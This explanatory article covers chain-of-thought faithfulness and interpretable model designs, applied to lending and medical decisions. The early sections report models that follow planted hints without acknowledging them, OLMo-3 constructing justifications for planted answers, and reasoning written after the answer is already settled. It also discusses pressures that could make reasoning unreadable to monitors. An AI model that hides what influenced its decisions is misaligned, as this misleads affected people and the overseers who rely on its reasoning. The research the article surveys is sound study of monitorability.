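If necessity matters, it should be harder for a model to use a hint without mentioning it when the hint requires calculation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this in October on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple hint stated the wrong answer outright, while the complex one gave it as a sum such as (X + D) mod 4. Counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on, X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which points to option C.

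Dhoot and colleagues measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always showed the calculation.

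This supports the idea that hard steps tend to appear in the text. But the experiment can't show whether the model failed to work out the hint or was less inclined to use it after reasoning explicitly. Which steps are hard also depends on the model. Writing out the reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on multi-digit multiplication by 44 to 56 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12.

Many decisions about people need little calculation. A model can link a postcode or a foreign name to risk in a single step without needing to write that step down, so the influence may not appear in its written reasoning.

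### Clues in the case file

A lender's model would find most of its information in documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters where a model finds its information. They gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and it was either a plain summary or raw emails, notes and browsing history.

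They then measured how often the answer followed the preference without any decision to do so appearing in the chain of thought. In all 15 models, this happened more often with tool material than with user messages, by 3 to 21 percentage points. It also happened more often with raw documents than with summaries in 28 of 30 comparisons.

Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between the two channels in seven models but widened it in four, so it was not a reliable fix. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models did worse on user messages.

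These experiments concern a user's preferences, not facts about an applicant, so they are only indirect evidence about lending. Still, hint tests that put every clue in the user's message may overstate how well a model would document a decision based on a case file.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that every omission counts as unfaithfulness in the hint test. Any short text about a large computation must omit details, and what remains can still be true. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the chains of thought had affected those answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

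A hint can also affect the answer through the model's written reasoning. For example, a manager's note recommending rejection might lead the model to write at length about a late payment and briefly about a stable job, and this one-sided text might then produce the rejection. The text would be part of the cause but would not show why it was one-sided. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to investigate such cases by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning and seeing where the answers begin to shift.

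Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 attempts, the chance was close to 90% for one small model but below 50% for the two others. With hidden metadata or visual markers, extra attempts barely raised the chance.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a rejected applicant normally gets only one account of the decision. If each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful accounts is sound, but an applicant whose nationality influenced the decision needs to know that, and an incomplete account could omit it.

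Readers are also poor at judging which parts of a chain of thought mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), language models tried to identify the steps that actually influenced the answers to mathematics problems. Larger models could do better than chance, but their overall performance was very low.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can come before the written answer and still be too late to have produced it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, which Goodfire published in March, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and tried to determine the final answer in three ways:

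- A probe trained on the model's activations predicted the answer.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, without finishing its reasoning.
- Another language model read the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the text caught up later. For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

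In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence never changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*.

Some of the visible hesitation was genuine. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking occurred in 4.5% of steps when the probe was less confident and 2.0% when it was confident throughout. In a question about the programming language Python, the probe's prediction changed around where the text noted a difference between two versions.

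A confident probe shows that the answer can be predicted from the activations, but the model may not have made a decision yet. The forced answers make an early decision more plausible, since the model could often give its final answer long before it stopped reasoning. The later text might still have served as a check that could have overturned the answer, but a lender couldn't present the reasons in that text as the ones that produced the decision.

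### A test with planted rules

*Pando*, an April 2026 benchmark by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, measures how much a model's own account helps someone predict its decisions, which none of these experiments shows. It uses 720 small language models trained to follow known rules. Each model received ten inputs, such as a car's price, colour and miles per gallon, and answered yes or no according to a decision tree that used one to four of them. The other tasks were choosing films and identifying policy violations.

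Zhong and colleagues trained one third of the models to give the true rule as their reason and another third to cite a false rule based on entirely different inputs. The rest received no training in explanation. A language model acting as an investigator received ten decisions from one of these models and, in most conditions, one other source of information. It wrote a rule, which a second language model used to predict 90 other decisions.

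They also proved a limit on what access to a model's internals can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here I is the information that the internal evidence provides about a new decision, beyond the inputs, the known decisions and the model's explanation. The proof starts with the best investigator, who always predicts the more probable decision. New evidence can raise accuracy by at most the average shift it causes in that probability, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that shift. If I is 0.02 nats (natural units), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already contains everything relevant, I is zero and examining the model's internals does not improve accuracy.

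When I is large, the limit is higher than any possible gain. A yes/no decision contains at most 0.69 nats, for which the formula allows a gain of 59 percentage points, but if guessing already gets half the answers right, the gain can't exceed 50 points.

| Information in addition to the ten decisions | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
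| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Nothing, but a program searches for matching decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points on either side. Faithful explanations were the most useful information, while unfaithful ones were worse than no explanation. *Relevance patching*, which scores the inputs using a modified gradient calculation, beat the model's own explanation by 3.3 points when the model had no training in explanation and by 5.6 points when its explanations were false. It was 2.4 points behind when the model's explanations were true. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable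 benefit over the ten decisions alone.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why, and found that whether an input belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% for plain gradients, but at most about 2% for the sparse autoencoder and logit lens. Scores from the last two methods mostly reflected other things, such as which input it was.

The gains from internal access look smaller beside the last row of the table, where a program that used only the ten decisions came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when explanations were false. However, the program relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know. The models were also small, with about two billion weights, and had clearly labelled inputs, so the results may not carry over to larger models or less tidy tasks. Even on these models and tasks,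 no method exceeded 61% when a rule used four inputs and the model had no explanation training.

An auditor also can't tell from an explanation alone which column of the table applies, and has to check the explanation against the model's decisions. The ten known cases made that possible here, which may be why false explanations reduced accuracy by only about two points.

### Will the reasoning stay readable?

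Korbak and colleagues call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Researchers have already used it to catch models exploiting flaws in their training tasks and to find faults in safety tests. Even incomplete reasoning text can be useful for these purposes, because one clear statement of a bad intention is enough to justify an investigation. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

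They give four reasons why readability might be lost:

- **More training on outcomes.** If developers reward only correct answers, nothing keeps the reasoning in ordinary language, and it may drift away from it.
- **Training on the reasoning itself.** Rewarding a chain of thought for being short or inoffensive may make it a worse record of how the model reached its answer.
- **Indirect pressure.** The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can also change the reasoning.
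- **New designs.** Some experimental models reason in lists of numbers instead of words and may not need to write anything down.

Dhoot and colleagues observed such changes in OLMo-3, whose developers published versions from several training stages. After training on worked examples, the model did not acknowledge the hint in 43% of the cases where it followed one. It often wrote that its own calculation disagreed with the planted answer. After training on preferred answers, the figure rose to 57%, and the model more often constructed a justification for the planted answer. Its account of its behaviour therefore got worse, even though it followed fewer hints.

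*Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that commercial as well as technical pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models by reading their chains of thought. It recommends developing standards to measure readability and using them in decisions about development and release. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring *legibility*, whether a reader can follow the text, and *coverage*, whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Neither measure establishes that the model used that reasoning.

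Publishing the reasoning might also lead developers to train it to look acceptable, and for this reason Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether users should see it.

### What a rejected applicant can do with the text

In *The Glass Box Paradox*, the law professor Nita Farahany (2025) imagines a bank refusing a software engineer a mortgage. The bank attributes 40% of the decision to late payments, 30% to heavy card use and 30% to a short credit history. The engineer has never paid late, uses 10% of her available credit and has a ten-year credit history. Someone made up the percentages afterwards to approximate what the system might have done.

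A language model could produce an equally specific and equally false explanation. The lender should therefore keep the chain of thought from the original decision rather than rely on a reply requested later. The final answer is also a poor substitute for the chain of thought. In Young's keyword analysis, about 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did.

The stored text is most useful as a list of claims to check. If it refers to three late payments and the file contains one, the applicant has an error to contest, whatever else influenced the decision. If it gives a late payment as the main reason, the lender can remove that payment from the file and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the model then consistently accepts the application, the applicant has a counterfactual explanation. If the model still rejects it, the late payment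 was not decisive.

The same method can test factors that the text leaves out. A lender can check whether nationality affects a decision by changing the stated nationality and comparing the results, although other details in the file may still indicate the applicant's nationality.

Farahany ranks explanations by what the recipient can do with them. At the lowest level, people learn only that a company used AI. At the second, they get a rough account of the reasons. At the third, they can ask what would happen if a particular fact were different, and rerunning the model answers that question. At the fourth, they can dispute the decision before a human reviewer, and at the fifth, a successful dispute leads to changes in the system. Farahany thinks almost no company offers the third level.

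## Can a network be built so that its steps are readable?

The methods described so far try to explain a network after training. Developers can instead design a network so that people can understand at least one step of its computation. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) sort these designs by what they show the reader: scores for the inputs, transparent functions, named concepts, typical cases or logical rules.

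### Deciding from named concepts

In a *concept bottleneck model*, a neural network first scores an image for each concept on a list, and a second stage then chooses the answer from those scores alone. In the original 2020 design, the second stage is a weighted sum, like a scorecard. Developers train the model to predict both the concepts and the answer, so they need training images labelled with both.

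Suppose such a model uses a photograph to classify a mark on the skin as either basal cell carcinoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. A positive score means the model detected the concept, and a positive total means it classified the mark as carcinoma. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Score for this image | Weight towards carcinoma | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-grey nests | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
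| Regular pigment network | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Branching blood vessels | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The model diagnoses carcinoma, mainly because of the blue-grey nests. A doctor who looks at the photograph and sees no nests can set that score to zero, which lowers the total to −2.0 and changes the diagnosis to a mole. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case like this. The model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and diagnosed basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

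The contributions are the numbers the model adds up, so the second stage needs no separate explanation. But the first stage is still an ordinary neural network, and the table doesn't show why it detected nests that weren't there.

### When a concept score carries more than its name

The numerical scores passed to the second stage can contain information beyond what the concept's name describes, a problem called *leakage*. For example, the first stage might give blue-grey nests a score of 2.0 in carcinomas and 2.1 in melanomas. A doctor would read both scores as "present", but the second stage can learn to use the difference. Similarly, in a lending model, a score for "unstable income" could carry information about nationality.

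Leakage gets worse as the list of concepts grows. Suppose the first stage ends with two activations, a and b, and the model scores two "concepts" as a + b and a − b. Half the sum of the scores is a, and half their difference is b, so the second stage can recover both activations, whatever the concepts are called. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier work in which a second stage using an untrained concept layer matched an opaque model's accuracy once there were about as many concepts as activations.

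One way to detect leakage is to replace the concepts with random words and retrain the model. If it is just as accurate, its accuracy doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. De Santis and colleagues tried this on photographs of 200 bird species, using an existing method that marks each concept as present only in images of the species it belongs to. With random words, the model came close to the opaque network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. This happened because a concept marked as present only in pictures of barn swallows identifies the species, whatever the concept is called.

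Limiting how many concepts a decision can depend on reduces leakage. An earlier measure, the number of effective concepts, counts the nonzero weights per class. De Santis and colleagues instead count *contributing* concepts, the fewest concepts whose contributions, ignoring signs, make up at least a chosen share of the total. In the skin example, the contributions are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.8, for a total of 5.0. The two largest are enough to reach 80% of that total, but reaching 95% takes all three. The published figure is an average over images and classes.

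### Taking the concepts from a trained network

Concepts that experts or language models choose in advance may not suit the task. For skin images, De Santis and colleagues found that language models had suggested "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. Their own method, which MIT publicised in March 2026, starts from what a trained network has already learned:

1. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's activations into candidate concepts.
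2. GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, names each concept after comparing ten images that activate it with ten that don't.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. The researchers train a new concept layer on those labels, followed by a weighted sum with few nonzero weights.

The method doesn't use the autoencoder's feature activations as the concept scores, because a feature's name is only a guess about what it responds to. Step 3 gives the new layer examples of what the name means.

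The table compares models in which an average of five concepts covers at least 95% of the contribution.

| Images | Original opaque network | MIT method | Best other concept method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2018) | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The method clearly improves on the alternatives, but it is still less accurate than an opaque model. On skin lesions the gap is 6.6 percentage points, or about 100 extra mistakes in a test set of roughly 1,500 images. De Santis told MIT News, in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, that opaque models still outperform the method.

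Allowing more concepts narrows the gap, but some of that gain comes from leakage. On the bird images, real concepts did better than random words when the model used three to five per prediction. With about ten or more, the two did about equally well. The five-concept results are therefore the most informative, though even with five, random words did much better than chance.

The concept scores also contain errors. Their AUC against GPT-4.1's labels averaged 0.90 for birds, 0.81 for skin lesions, and only 0.67 for the worst tenth of the skin concepts. GPT-4.1's labels may also be wrong, so these figures show only that the concepts are consistent enough to learn. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended.

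Cost is a weak reason not to try the method on an image classifier. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or around $12 for the 73 skin concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar method based on CLIP, a model that links images and text. The method uses a language model to rate the candidate concepts and discards those with low ratings, including shortcuts such as the background of a photograph. Discarding them probably produces a better classifier but, as with the pruned rules described earlier, it may hide a mistake that the original network makes.

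### Typical cases and separate curves

A *prototype network* compares the input with representative cases that it learned during training. Its score for a class usually has the form

score = w₁ × similarity to case 1 + w₂ × similarity to case 2 + …

For a photograph of a bird, the explanation might be that its similarity to a stored picture of a barn swallow is 0.9, which is multiplied by a weight of 2 to contribute 1.8. A person can look at both pictures and judge whether the comparison is sensible. But a neural network calculates the similarity, so the explanation doesn't show whether the similarity came from the wings or the sky behind them.

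A *neural additive model* gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

Each small network has only one input, so a developer can plot it as a curve. The output for one person is a list of contributions and their total, as on a scorecard. The contributions are the terms the model adds up, rather than estimates made afterwards.

Like any sum of single-input curves, however, the model can't represent effects that depend on combinations of inputs. If the four cases in the earlier attribution example are equally common, the best-fitting additive model predicts a risk of 0.55 instead of 0.60 for an applicant with both missed payments and high debt. It also underestimates the risk by 0.05 for someone with neither problem and overestimates it by 0.05 for someone with only one.

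### Networks with most connections removed

These designs make the last step readable but leave the rest of the network unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network easier to read. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept across many other neurons, which should reduce superposition.

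They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each, removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. They replaced each removed part's activation with its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, *dense* models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

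1. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. That signal determines which mark the model predicts.

When the researchers removed the circuits and left everything else in place, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

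Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 50 tokens they give 0.04. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At that ratio, if training a dense model costs $10,000, training an equally capable sparse one would cost $1 million to $10 million. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost". The method also hasn't produced readable models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Gao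 and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. A sparse model is trained alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In one early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark.

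### Do the small circuits describe the model?

In February 2026, Jacob Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then tested whether removing parts of a model can produce a circuit the model never used.

In one test, the circuit had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", in sentences where the natural next word was "he" or "she". The model had no reason to have learned this nonsensical task, but about 30 nodes were still enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

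A second test used sentences with two people, where the right pronoun refers to the first. Drori selected the circuits using only sentences with one male and one female, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many circuits apparently did this, and they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% there, so it must have worked differently.

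A comment on the post offers a likely explanation. With enough parts to choose from, a search can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel out, leaving a small circuit that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The commenter recommends removing random or deliberately unfavourable combinations of parts instead.

Drori set removed activations to zero, whereas OpenAI replaced them with averages. He thinks using averages may give larger but more faithful circuits. He blames the method used to find circuits, not sparse training itself. Even so, his results mean that a small, readable circuit needs testing on cases not used to find it, as OpenAI did with long lists.

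Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without choosing a task in advance. They set one weight to zero, find where in a text the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a rule describing those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies, and afterwards only where it doesn't.

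Suppose the model's average error is 2.00 normally and 2.10 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies reduces the error to 2.02, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the error only to 2.09, the remaining places account for 10%. Both figures pass, because the first must be at least 75% and the second at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text.

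In the strictest version, which repeats the test on ten new samples of text, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a rule that passed. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training therefore helps a lot, but most of the nonzero weights still have no known short description, though some may have one that the language model missed.

Another option is to limit how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can be active for any token. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well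 and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the dense one.

When Korznikov and colleagues compressed one of the network's sparse blocks into a dense one, each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. This result supports the superposition hypothesis, at least for a small model.

Developers can also make a finished model sparser, but this changes how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to do this for attention. On two tasks, only about 40% to 50% of the most important attention heads in GPT-2 were also among the most important in the sparse version. A provider that uses the sparse version can explain that model, but the explanation doesn't apply to the original.

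### Language models sold as interpretable

Guide Labs applies the concept bottleneck to a much larger language model. In February 2026, the company's *Steerling-8B* presented a model with about eight billion weights as the first that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to its training data. In June, the company released an invitation-only preview of Clarity, a chat service built on the model.

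Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a model with a concept module just before its last step. The module splits the list of numbers for each token into three parts: concepts with labels, concepts without labels, and a remainder. Because the last step is linear, the score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. For example, a score of 3.8 might consist of 2.1 from labelled concepts, 1.4 from unlabelled ones and 0.3 from the remainder.

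As with Shapley values, a correct total is weak evidence. Here, the remainder makes up whatever part of the score the concepts don't account for. The explanation's value depends on how much of the score comes from labelled concepts and whether the labels are accurate. During training, Guide Labs sometimes drops the remainder to reduce the model's reliance on it. An automated system supplied the labels from a list of more than 33,000 concepts.

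In the report, Guide Labs acknowledges some of these limits. It says that the design doesn't make the whole model understandable, and gives an example of leakage in which a "sports" concept also carries information about gender. It also explains that it traces an output to training data by finding similar passages, and doesn't claim that those passages caused the output. The launch announcements are less clear about this.

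Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also reports that the performance penalty for adding concepts stays small and fixed as models grow. If that holds for much larger models, it would be a big advantage over weight sparsity. But these are the company's own results. They cover capability and interpretability scores the company chose, and don't show whether an explanation helps an outsider catch a mistake.

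In a forum discussion of the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, one reader worried that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The concepts contribute directly to the scores, which partly addresses this worry, but a concept's numbers could still carry information other than what its label describes. Retraining a smaller version with random labels, as De Santis and colleagues did for images, would help show how much the labels matter.

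In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) describe a chatbot with a panel that lists the concepts behind each chunk of a reply, along with similar passages from the training data. The user can strengthen or suppress a concept. Tracing a reply to parts of the prompt was still planned in June. In one demonstration, the model described a computer scientist as a man. After the user suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral, and Plant and Guo conclude that people can be more confident using the chatbot to support hiring.

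That conclusion goes too far, because a model can write neutral sentences and still rate women's applications lower. An employer would learn more by applying the earlier nationality test to gender and comparing the results with and without the gender concept suppressed.

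## Would an interpretable model have been as accurate?

Providers usually justify an opaque model by its accuracy. Anyone with the data can check whether it is more accurate by fitting an interpretable model to the same cases and comparing the two on cases that were not used to train either. The check is easiest for *structured data*, meaning tables in which each row is a person and each column is a fact such as age or number of late payments. Lenders, hospitals and courts base many decisions on such tables, and statisticians had interpretable models for them long before neural networks became common.

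### Three kinds of readable model

A *scorecard*, like the one that gave the 45-year-old loan applicant 15 points, uses whole numbers. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of a logistic regression tends to produce an inaccurate scorecard. An algorithm called RiskSLIM instead searches for points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average prediction error + λ × number of inputs with nonzero points

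A larger λ gives a shorter card. Even ten inputs allow 21¹⁰ possible scorecards, about 17 trillion, so the algorithm has to rule out large groups of them at once. According to Rudin, it takes only a few minutes if the number of inputs is moderate.

A *sparse decision tree* reaches its answer through a few yes/no questions. To build one, a program minimises the share of training cases the tree gets wrong, plus λ times the number of leaves. With λ at 0.01, it adds a leaf only if this lowers the error by at least one percentage point. A short list of if-then rules works similarly.

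A *generalised additive model* replaces the points with a curve for each input:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

Here p is the probability of the outcome, such as default, and β is a starting value. The logarithm lets the sum take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, and in a scorecard it is a set of steps. The neural additive model in the previous section uses a small network for each curve. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) uses small decision trees, and it can add a few terms that depend on two inputs, each of which a person can still plot as a grid.

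### Rudin's claim about accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models are necessarily less interpretable. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful inputs. She argues that once such data is well prepared, complex models such as neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short rule list.

She bases this partly on a project to predict faults in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Benchmarks usually keep the data fixed, so they can't measure this advantage.

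Her second example is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build and then explain a black box that predicts default. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the other models on the contest data.

Her best-known comparison is weaker evidence. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that predict an arrest within two years for:

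- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. But Rudin explains that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, so the comparison doesn't show that simple rules can match a neural network. It suggests only that extra inputs may not improve accuracy. They can also do harm by introducing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

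### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin ε of the best model's error:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

If the best model is wrong in 20% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 21%. The argument has three steps:

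1. A limited amount of data can't single out one model, so many quite different models may be almost equally accurate.
2. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a simpler function can approximate closely.
3. That simpler function has nearly the same error, so it belongs to the set too.

The loan example shows how this can happen. The best additive model misses the combined effect of missed payments and debt, as the previous section showed, but loses very little accuracy.

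| Applicant's problems | Actual risk | Best additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Debt only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Missed payments only | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.55 |

If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, and the four groups are equally common, the average squared error is 0.1750 for a model that predicts the actual risks and 0.1775 for the additive model, so a margin of 0.005 would include both. The additive model also ranks the groups correctly and has the same AUC. A lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 50% would make the same decisions with either model.

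Now suppose the risk is 0.60 for people with exactly one of the problems and 0.10 for everyone else. The best additive model predicts 0.35 for all four groups, so it can't rank them. A decision tree with four leaves would still give the exact risks, so a provider that has tried only one kind of interpretable model hasn't ruled out the others.

The argument is weaker when there is a lot of precise data, which rules out more models and shrinks the set of those that are about equally accurate. It also requires inputs that mean something to a reader, or a short formula won't help. Someone has to choose how much accuracy a model in the set can lose, and a wide enough margin will always include a simple model. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, a loss of one percentage point means 100 extra mistakes. Rudin acknowledges that a simple model may exist and still be hard to find. She suspects that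 the theory is often true, which is a good reason to look for an interpretable model but not evidence that a particular search will succeed.

Models in the set can also disagree about individuals. Two models that are each wrong in 20% of cases may give different answers in up to 40% of all cases. Replacing an opaque model with an equally accurate scorecard could therefore change which applicants a lender refuses.

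### How large the gap has been

In an early comparison on a public collection of datasets, the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). For example, if always guessing the more common outcome is wrong in 30% of cases and a complex model is wrong in 10%, a simple model with 90% of that improvement is wrong in 12%. Whether the difference of two percentage points matters depends on the decision.

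A larger comparison used nearly 100 datasets on subjects such as medical diagnosis, bankruptcy and pricing. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that a more explainable model could replace the opaque one without losing accuracy on almost 70% of them. The researchers recommend fitting a simple model first and using it as the benchmark for an opaque one. That seems right, because replacing the opaque model would lose accuracy on the other 30% or so, which is too many to assume either result in advance.

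*An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) used records of about 54,000 admissions to three Johns Hopkins hospitals. Nurses there already used an 18-item scorecard to identify patients likely to fall. The researchers kept the scorecard's format and risk thresholds but recalculated the points from the data. They required that no item lower the risk and that, for example, an older age group never get fewer points than a younger one. They compared the new scorecard with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

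| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Existing scorecard | 0.86 |
| Scorecard with new points | 0.90 |
| The same, with extra items from patient records | 0.91 |
| XGBoost with the extra items | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement over the existing scorecard did not require an opaque model, but XGBoost's remaining advantage is not trivial. The best scorecard misranks 9% of pairs of high-risk and low-risk patients, while XGBoost misranks 6%, a third fewer.

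The researchers labelled patients mainly by how many intensive prevention measures they had received, such as bed alarms, so these figures don't measure how well either model predicts falls. Falls occurred in fewer than 1% of the stays, and 108 of the 498 stays with a recorded fall ended up in the low-risk group. XGBoost's advantage may therefore lie partly in predicting what nurses do. The researchers also left out about 13,000 stays with intermediate levels of care, which probably made both models look better.

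The researchers also varied the number of measures that made a patient high-risk. XGBoost's reliance on one item, needing help to move, ranged from 11% to 35% of its total, while no item's share of the scorecard's points changed by more than 2.9 percentage points. This suggests that the scorecard is more stable, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because one comes from Shapley values and the other from the scorecard's points.

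### Newer models for tables

The most useful recent evidence comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes an additive model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It tested 16 models on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 because they represented realistic prediction tasks. The best model, a neural network, had an Elo rating of 1569, compared with 1292 for the EBM and 919 for linear models. The 277-point gap between the neural network and the EBM means that the neural network should beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets.

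Elo ratings count wins, however small. The table gives the AUC on six of the datasets.

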